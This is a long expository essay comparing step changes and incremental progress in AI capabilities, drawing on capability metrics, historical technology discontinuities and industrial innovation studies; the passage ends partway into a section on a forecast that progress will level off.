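# Step changes and incremental progress in AI, and which of them the market rewards

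## What separates a step change from incremental progress?

People describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) either as step changes, in which a new model can suddenly do what no earlier model could, or as incremental progress, in which capability grows through many small gains in training methods, data, hardware and software, few of them remarkable alone. The difference matters for forecasting, because extending a past trend works well for incremental progress and badly for step changes. It also matters for business, because if markets reward incremental improvement over breakthroughs, as some claim, AI companies have a reason to keep progress gradual. Testing that claim first requires defining "step change", "breakthrough" and "reward", which are all loose terms.

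### Measuring a jump in years

A step change, or discontinuity, is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. Incremental progress consists of many small improvements, each close to the existing trend, which together may add up to a very large gain. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, measures an advance's distance from the trend in years, by how much earlier it arrived than the old rate of progress would have delivered it.

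Suppose the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, rises by 10 points a year. Six months after the last record, a new model scores 25 points higher. At the old rate, that gain would have taken two and a half years, so subtracting the six months that passed gives a jump of two years. If the same gain had come after thirty months without a release, the model would be exactly on the trend, however startling it looked to users who had seen nothing new for so long.

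How many years of progress a jump must cover to count as a step change is a matter of convention. AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred or more "large". Those thresholds suit ships and bridges, which have centuries of records. Large language models have only a few years of usable scores, and a jump of even one or two years would throw off most forecasts.

After the jump, the score in the invented case may go back to rising 10 points a year. This is a level shift, in which progress stays two years ahead of the old schedule but gets no further ahead. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Suppose the score never jumps but starts to rise by 20 points a year. Nobody notices anything on the day of the change. After two years the score is 20 points above the old line, where the level shift would have put it at once, and after five years it is 50 points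 above. A forecaster who mistakes a slope change for a one-off jump will guess too low by more each year, while the opposite mistake leads to guesses that are too high.

A jump and a faster rate of progress can also occur together, as they did in 1987, when the record temperature for superconductors jumped by 140 years' worth of progress and then began rising faster. The statistical method an analyst uses may determine which of the two they can find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. It had fitted two straight lines and required them to meet at the break, a model that can detect a change of slope but not a jump.

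### Two yardsticks for AI

Single benchmarks wear out quickly, because new models soon score close to 100% and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

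expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes D. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from all the results, and C is the model's ECI. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

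METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, built the other yardstick, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Models then try the same tasks several times each, and METR scores every attempt as pass or fail. The suite has about 230 tasks, lasting from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR (2026) fits this curve to each model's results:

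chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the number of hours the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 should succeed on half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. The eight hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the AI system can run unattended. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human did.

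The two formulas are nearly the same, except that the time horizon uses the logarithm of task length where the ECI uses benchmark difficulty. This helps explain why the two measures can track each other even though their charts look so different. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would mean a horizon eight times as long, so a steady rise in the ECI becomes a steepening curve on a chart of the horizon in hours.

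### How the metric, the scale and the period change the verdict

Pass/fail scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general mechanism. An underlying score rises smoothly with a model's size, but only results above a threshold count as successes, so the measured performance jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed the effect with arithmetic in their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits, by contrast, falls in even steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues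 found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had reported as appearing suddenly in larger models.

Scoring rules may not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues replaced pass/fail accuracy with continuous measures on two exam-style benchmarks, and performance still began to improve only after the model's prediction error in training had dropped below a certain point. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Sun and Wang on two sets of models (1,186 and 4,569), in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. All of these studies plot ability against size or training error, while a step change here means a jump over time. Ability that rises smoothly with size can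 still jump over time if a developer's next model is ten times larger than its last.

Scores with a ceiling distort in the other direction, making late progress look slow. Going from 90% to 99% correct adds nine points, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, yet each step cuts errors tenfold. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the percentage and the "number of nines" describe the same capability but give opposite pictures of whether the most expensive models keep their lead. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can also show different gains for the same improvement. By Epoch AI's formula, a rise in the ECI from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, purely because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

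Whether a result looks like a step change also depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. If a time horizon of one hour doubles every six months, it grows to two, four and then eight hours. On a logarithmic scale, the eight-hour model is exactly on trend. On a linear scale, it is six months early, because the horizon grew by four hours in the last half-year and by two in the half-year before. Every later model in the series will also be six months early, which suggests that a straight line was the wrong trend. AI Impacts had the same problem with the tonnage of British warships, which has eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress against linear or exponential trends and none against a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

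Whether a model looks like a step change also depends on the period used to measure the trend. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. A model that doubles the record after 131 days is therefore 65 days ahead of the trend since 2019, on the trend since 2023, and 42 days behind the trend since 2024.

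A step change must also exceed the measurement error, which is large. In a note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, one of the main researchers behind it gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026). The same researcher advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

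Lizka (2026) goes further in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, arguing that slopes and speed-ups mean nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the complaint to the ECI and the time horizon, arguing that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better". Stating a jump in years removes the units but solves only part of the problem, since stretching one part of the scale still changes the number of years. The scale problem is a good reason to distrust any step change that appears on only one metric. It seems a weaker reason to give up on trends, because a jump of several years on several differently built measures would be hard to attribute to the scale.

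### How companies make and sell a model

Before training a large language model for release, researchers run small and medium-scale experiments to find out which ideas work, and they often use existing models to generate synthetic training data. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. During post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as reaching a correct solution. The final training run includes the pre-training and post-training of the version that the company releases, but not the earlier experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on computing power for research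 and development in 2024.

Companies sell inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, by subscription or by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Customers usually use the model inside software, often called a harness, that supplies tools, files and instructions. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement that software engineers noticed during 2025 to harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code rather than to better models. If so, a product can make a step change without a step change in its model.

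### New ideas and large gains

A breakthrough is a new idea or method that departs from current practice, whether or not measured capability jumps when it appears. Refinement makes an existing model or product cheaper, faster, more reliable or somewhat more capable. The ECI scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025 include large and small gains from both new and familiar ideas, although people tend to assume that new ideas bring the large gains and familiar ones the small gains.

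OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning models came three months before the large gain it led to. Its o1-preview model, released in September 2024, was trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135, only 3 points above the best model then available without such training, and the error ranges overlapped widely. OpenAI released o1 in December, after more work on the same method. That model scored 142, about 8 points above the best conventional model at the time.

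GPT-4 achieved a large gain with known methods. OpenAI released it in March 2023 after training it with about 70 times the computing power of GPT-3, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. GPT-4's 50% time horizon was about five minutes, against 36 seconds for a version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It gained 7 points on the ECI in a year, which is close to the trend for that period, so even a large gain need not be a step change. GPT-4 also doesn't fit the usual contrast between departing from existing practice and refining it, because its methods changed little but the undertaking was too large to call a refinement. Greater scale doesn't guarantee a large gain, either. GPT-4.5, a bigger conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 5 points below o1 on the ECI.

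Most advances in AI use familiar methods and bring small gains. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out eleven weeks after Opus 4 and scored less than one point higher.

### What it means for the market to reward something

The claim that markets reward incremental improvement is really three claims, because customers, investors and competition hand out different rewards.

Customers reward an improvement by switching supplier, using more, or accepting a higher price. How much they will pay depends on what they need. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI system's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Once the success rate on tasks of that length nears 100%, a better model is worth almost nothing extra to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and so keeps benefiting from every advance.

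Investors fund a company or value it more highly based on what they expect from it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports the half-serious view that METR's time-horizon chart is holding up the world's stock market. If investors have already priced in that curve, a release that matches it may bring in substantial revenue without changing the company's value. A surprising research result can raise a company's value before there is anything to sell.

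Competition rewards a strategy when firms that don't follow it lose market share or leave the business. For AI breakthroughs, much depends on how easily rivals can copy them. Denain and Wu observe that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The rival can read publications, train on the leading model's outputs, or simply be encouraged by knowing that the result is possible. A laboratory might discover a new training method and double its valuation, only for a rival to copy the method within months and win the customers with a cheaper version. Investors would then have rewarded the breakthrough, while customers rewarded the refinement. Whether the laboratory falls behind depends on how soon it can find the next idea and whether anyone will still fund the search.

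## How often have other technologies jumped, and what followed?

AI Impacts surveyed 38 past trends in about 21 areas of technology to help judge whether AI was likely to advance abruptly. The trends ranged from the height of the tallest structure to the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

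For each trend, the researchers collected the best figure they could confirm at each date. They chose the period and the curve, linear or exponential, that seemed to describe progress up to that point, and used the average rate over that period to convert each advance into years of progress. They reconsidered the trend at every new data point, so a burst of fast progress could become the standard that later advances had to beat (AI Impacts, 2019). Finally, a researcher judged whether the old trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust".

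The search found 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of a century or more. Only 20 of the 88 were robust. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, and five more, including the Eiffel Tower in 1889 and the Burj Khalifa in 2009, produced one of between ten years and a century. The other 48 stood out only against trends that were too noisy, short or sparse to extend with any confidence.

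AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten large, robust cases. The table adds the size of each jump.

| Event | Date | Record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
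| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
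| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons made the biggest jump. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had doubled in power twice, from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of eleven more doublings, or over 5,500 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates around 7,000 years from more detailed data, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

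The jump was in power per kilogram, however, not in power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the weapons, over the nine bombs that existed by the end of the 1946 tests raises the figure to $111,000 a ton. The comparison favours conventional bombs because it counts only the cost of their explosive, but it shows no sign of a leap in value for money. A large gain came soon afterwards. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that killing with nuclear bombs cost about as much as killing by firebombing at the end of the war, and a tenth as much by 1950.

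### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which only counts technologies that can make the whole crossing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) shows how this turned gradual progress in aviation into a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, after sixteen years of improvements in speed. Alcock and Brown then crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic record reflected all those improvements at once.

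The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must start out at several thousand miles an hour, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone tracking the rising speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. A jump in one measure can therefore be predictable from progress in another.

Jumps were also much more common in the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of its overall performance or value. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A builder can push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25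 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but the shell was small and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month.

New science contributed directly to only two of the ten cases, nuclear weapons and the superconductor. For nuclear weapons, timing and money mattered too. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists did not consider such weapons plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on them. The prospect of an enormous gain may have attracted the money, since a small annual budget would have bought no weapon.

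A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American syphilis deaths, partly because the drug it replaced had worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. The printing press did not produce a robust jump in the number of books either, although it sped up growth, so that output doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the records are poor, and two obscure earlier gins may have made far bigger jumps.

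### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound, not as the chance that a technology picked at random will have one. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the web for images of abrupt graphs, then studied the promising ones. Even in this collection, large, robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend, and the chance of one in any given year was about 0.1%.

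The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get closer to a true base rate. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read enough about each to decide whether its history contained one. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, or 24% of the 50. To compare this with AI Impacts' 32%, he guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

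Sempere also estimated that, excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after a technology began, counting from 1750 for technologies older than that. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at all, and about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. The second figure matches AI Impacts' rate, though the two averages cover very different periods.

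AI Impacts had already studied seven of the 12 technologies whose jumps Sempere rated as big, and had confirmed three of those jumps as large and robust. Applying that rate to all 12, instead of the questionable guess of one third, gives 5 in 50 rather than 4, a trivial difference given so few cases. A more serious problem is that the list mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A field contains many technologies and therefore has many chances to produce a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

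Sempere also did not use measurements, so he could include technologies with no good data but had to rely heavily on his own judgement. He counted the growth of the petroleum industry after 1850 as a big jump, but consumption of a product can soar even when it is only slightly better than the one it replaces, and a household that switched fuels may have noticed only a modest improvement. He also listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the existing type, and the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate when they appeared in 1959.

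Another objection to both counts is that, with enough hindsight, an analyst can nearly always find some quantity that rose smoothly before a famous breakthrough, which doesn't help people who weren't tracking it. European ships may have grown gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. The objection is fair. A jump measured in years shows only how much an advance would have surprised someone who had the data and extended the trend, and an advance that was exactly on trend can still overwhelm everyone else.

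### Faster progress after a jump

A jump often marked the start of a faster trend. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. The record for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The speed record for aircraft rose by 16 miles an hour a year until the British Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour a year afterwards. Explosives sped up the most. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. That is a doubling every year and a half, whereas chemical explosives had taken about five centuries to double in power.

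Grace calls the link between jumps and faster progress a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link may come from the method, because when a trend steepens sharply, the first new record will often look like a jump against the old rate, even if it is the first of many similar steps. The link is still useful to forecasters, who should not assume that progress will return to its former pace after a jump.

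There are also clear exceptions. Starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record five times in a century, from about 13 metres to 146.5. Nobody then built anything taller for almost four thousand years. Nobody launched a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. Egypt's kings and the Great Eastern's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had spent heavily to build something huge, and a record that depends on such a patron can stand for a long time if nobody else wants to pay to break it.

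### Dominant designs

Technologies that firms make and sell in quantity tend to follow a more regular course. *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes a model that Utterback developed with William Abernathy in the 1970s. A new product is usually crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something that a few customers badly want. Neither makers nor buyers know yet which features matter, so designs vary widely, and small firms build them with skilled workers and general-purpose tools. Utterback and Abernathy call this the fluid phase.

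As customers gain experience, their demands become clearer and one arrangement of features, the dominant design, becomes standard. Competition then shifts towards price. Manufacturers invest in specialised machinery to make the standard product cheaply. This makes the product harder to change, because a new design may require a new factory. From then on, most innovation consists of small improvements to the product and how it is made. In the model, the number of competing firms peaks around the time the dominant design appears, then drops steeply.

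The car industry went through these stages in the early twentieth century. Between 1905 and 1909, Ford developed and sold five engines with two to six cylinders, each to test a new concept. It then settled on the Model T, and within fifteen years it was making 2 million a year without fundamentally changing the car. The number of American carmakers peaked at 75 in 1923, and almost a third closed or merged in the next two years.

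In semiconductors, most major new products came well before most of the sales. Utterback cites a study by John Tilton that counted 13 major product innovations between 1950 and 1968. Eight came in the first seven years, when the industry made less than 5% of its total sales from 1950 to 1968.

*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (Tushman and Anderson, 1986) divides technological jumps into two kinds. Competence-enhancing jumps build on what existing firms know how to do, and so tend to strengthen them. Competence-destroying jumps make that knowledge obsolete and open the industry to newcomers. Tushman and Anderson found support for these predictions among American airlines, cement producers and makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the 1960s and 1970s. The test was incomplete because the airlines had no competence-destroying jump to study.

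Anderson and Tushman's later paper, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, is less consistent with the idea that a technology jumps and then improves through refinement. It calls the period between a jump and the next dominant design the era of ferment, because rival versions of the new technology compete during it. Anderson and Tushman expected most of a technology's total improvement to come outside the later era of incremental change. In cement, glass and minicomputers, over periods of 24 to 92 years, they found that eras of ferment accounted for most of the technical progress, but sales always peaked after a dominant design had emerged.

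They also found that the version that made the original jump never became the dominant design, and that the dominant design lagged behind the best performance available at the time. The DC-3 airliner of 1936, one of Utterback's examples, was a similar compromise. It was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, though other aircraft were larger, faster or had a longer range. There was no major innovation in commercial aircraft design until the jets of the 1950s, but small refinements to the DC-3 halved the cost of carrying a passenger a mile.

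### How small improvements add up

The main inventions behind the light bulb, including the tungsten filament, were in place by 1909, but refinement continued to improve it greatly. By Utterback's figures, between 1909 and 1955 the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to 20 cents, its light output rose by 175%, and the labour needed to make it fell from three minutes to about eleven seconds. A dollar's worth of bulbs therefore gave 22 times as much light, even before allowing for inflation. Memory chips improved much faster. Utterback (1993) quotes Gomory and Schmitt, who credit incremental improvement with raising a chip's capacity from one bit to one million in twenty years, after the transistor had already been invented. That is equivalent to doubling every year.

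John Enos's *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962) is a classic comparison of inventions with later improvements. It follows nine processes that refiners introduced from 1913 onwards to crack petroleum, which means breaking up the heavy molecules in crude oil to make petrol. Enos divided the history of each process into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase of later improvement, when refiners built larger units, adopted advances from other industries and became more skilled at running the equipment. He concluded that the improvements made in the 1920s were as significant as the original processes, whether measured by costs, resource savings, output or almost anything else except originality.

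The alpha phase was slow too. For the nine cracking processes, the median gap between invention and the first commercial plant was 13 years. For 35 other products and processes, from the zip fastener to the jet engine, the gap averaged 13.6 years and ranged from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. A laboratory breakthrough can therefore be more than a decade old before it can produce a jump in what customers can buy.

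*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) uses unusually detailed cost records covering thirty years at several of DuPont's plants for rayon, an artificial fibre. It found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency. Later writers on innovation cite the study as evidence that incremental changes can have very large economic effects over time. Like Enos, Hollander studied a manufacturing process whose costs a company could track for decades. The balance between incremental and step changes may differ in industries where the product itself keeps changing.

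Wright's law gives this kind of improvement a mathematical form. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an American engineer who described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast costs fall. If b is about 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about $11.

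Because the law depends on total output and not on time, new products tend to improve faster. A factory that makes 100,000 units a year needs ten years to double a total of one million, but only about five weeks to double a total of 10,000. Two products with the same learning rate can therefore improve at very different speeds, which may be one reason progress often accelerates after a new technology appears.

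Costs also fall for reasons other than experience. Utterback argues that the speed of the decline depends on managers' decisions to change the design of the product and the process, along with growing skill on the factory floor. Landau and Rosenberg, in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, add the effect of plant size. Chemical engineers' rule of thumb is that doubling a plant's capacity raises its construction cost by only 60%, so capital cost per unit of capacity falls by a fifth. Larger plants also tend to contain better equipment, which makes it hard to separate savings due to scale from those due to improved technology.

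Landau and Rosenberg think the cumulative value of small improvements is immense and badly neglected, but they insist that these improvements depend on an earlier major innovation. Comparing the shares of progress due to breakthroughs and refinement can therefore mislead. If a breakthrough cuts costs by 10% and ten years of refinement cut them by a further 50%, most of the saving comes from refinement, but that refinement would not have been possible without the breakthrough.

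### Jumps that never show up

Some major innovations start out no better than what they replace. In fluid catalytic cracking, one of the nine processes that Enos studied, a powdered catalyst behaves like a liquid and flows between two vessels. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the process was no more profitable than existing ones when it reached the industry in 1942. Refining profits that year would not have shown that a breakthrough had occurred. The process's great potential emerged over the next fifty years through a long series of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

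Landau and Rosenberg describe this as a common problem in the chemical industry, where a promising technology may start out more expensive than the old one and attract investment only because its costs should fall quickly. Suppose the established product costs $100 and is no longer getting cheaper. A new product costs $200 after 1,000 units have been made, and its cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. It falls to $160, then $128, then $102 at 8,000 units, and the new product becomes cheaper than the old one at about 8,600 units. On a chart of the lowest available cost, the line stays flat until that point and then starts to slope downward, so the breakthrough appears without a jump and long after the invention. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive technology concerns established firms that dismiss such products while they are still inferior.

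In other cases one technology replaces another without disturbing the trend. AI Impacts examined how much information telecommunications could carry, and how far, from 1840 to 2015, a period that began with the telegraph and ended with optical fibre. It found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. The total capacity of transatlantic cables also grew smoothly between 1956 and 2018, although the cables laid before 1980 were copper and the later ones were optical fibre.

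## Have AI capabilities advanced in jumps?

Among the older technologies that AI Impacts studied, a jump often marked the start of a faster trend. Large language models seem to have followed a similar pattern when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Most of the models that companies and commentators have since described as leaps were close to this faster trend on the broadest measures.

### A jump and a steeper line

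Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the speed-up in 2024 used two lines that had to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drops that restriction. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the pooled results of several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

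Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line, which means a constant rate of progress. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, so both the level and the slope can differ between the two groups. A third is a straight line that may bend once if the data justify it. The other five get steeper over time, and range from a curve that speeds up only logarithmically to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

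A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few results would change which curve predicted best, and whether the conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data. One of these fills in the scores between releases, so that companies don't appear to progress faster just because they release models more often.

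Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for conventional models, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started above conventional ones and then improved two to three times as fast. The initial jump was modest, and most of the later gap came from the faster improvement. In September 2024, o1-preview was 3 points above the best conventional model on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's published scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a conventional model, and o3, a reasoning model, within two days of each other, and o3 scored 9 points higher.

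The exact speed is less certain, because on any one measure several of the steepening curves also predicted well. The cause is less certain too, because "reasoning" is a label for several changes that companies made within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Of the curves tested, only the separate lines and the bending line could have become flatter, and the other six cannot slow down. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but little evidence of how long the faster pace will last.

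Users' impressions are a poor guide to the rate of progress. Epoch AI found that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and that GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Those gains amount to 5.2 doublings in 33 months and 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months in both cases. Yet many people remember GPT-4 as a leap and found GPT-5 disappointing. By the time GPT-5 appeared they had already used o1 and o3, which had delivered much of the gain. (Averages over such long gaps also hide the change of pace in 2024.)

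### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

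Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can easily test a program, or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, millions of times. It can't do the same for a choice of research direction, which nobody may be able to judge for years. The three measures that sped up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, so they may overstate how much faster AI has improved in general.

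*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, described the same pattern in October 2025. The gains from reasoning were most striking where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, the best models' scores rose from about 10% to about 25% within the year, largely without bigger training runs.

In November 2026, METR tested AI models on less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon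 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, complete its researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

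Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a bleaker conclusion from the same kind of data. At a success rate of 80%, he puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Short horizons could still grow fast, but slow growth at high reliability would matter to anyone who can't check every result. The range of messy work AI can do may be growing quickly while its reliability improves more slowly.

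### A forecast that progress would level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published a very different reading of METR's data in February 2026. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

Here B is the capability of the base model, which depends on its size, its data and its ordinary training. R is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the main version, B and R both follow S-curves. Each grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point halfway to its maximum, then levels off.

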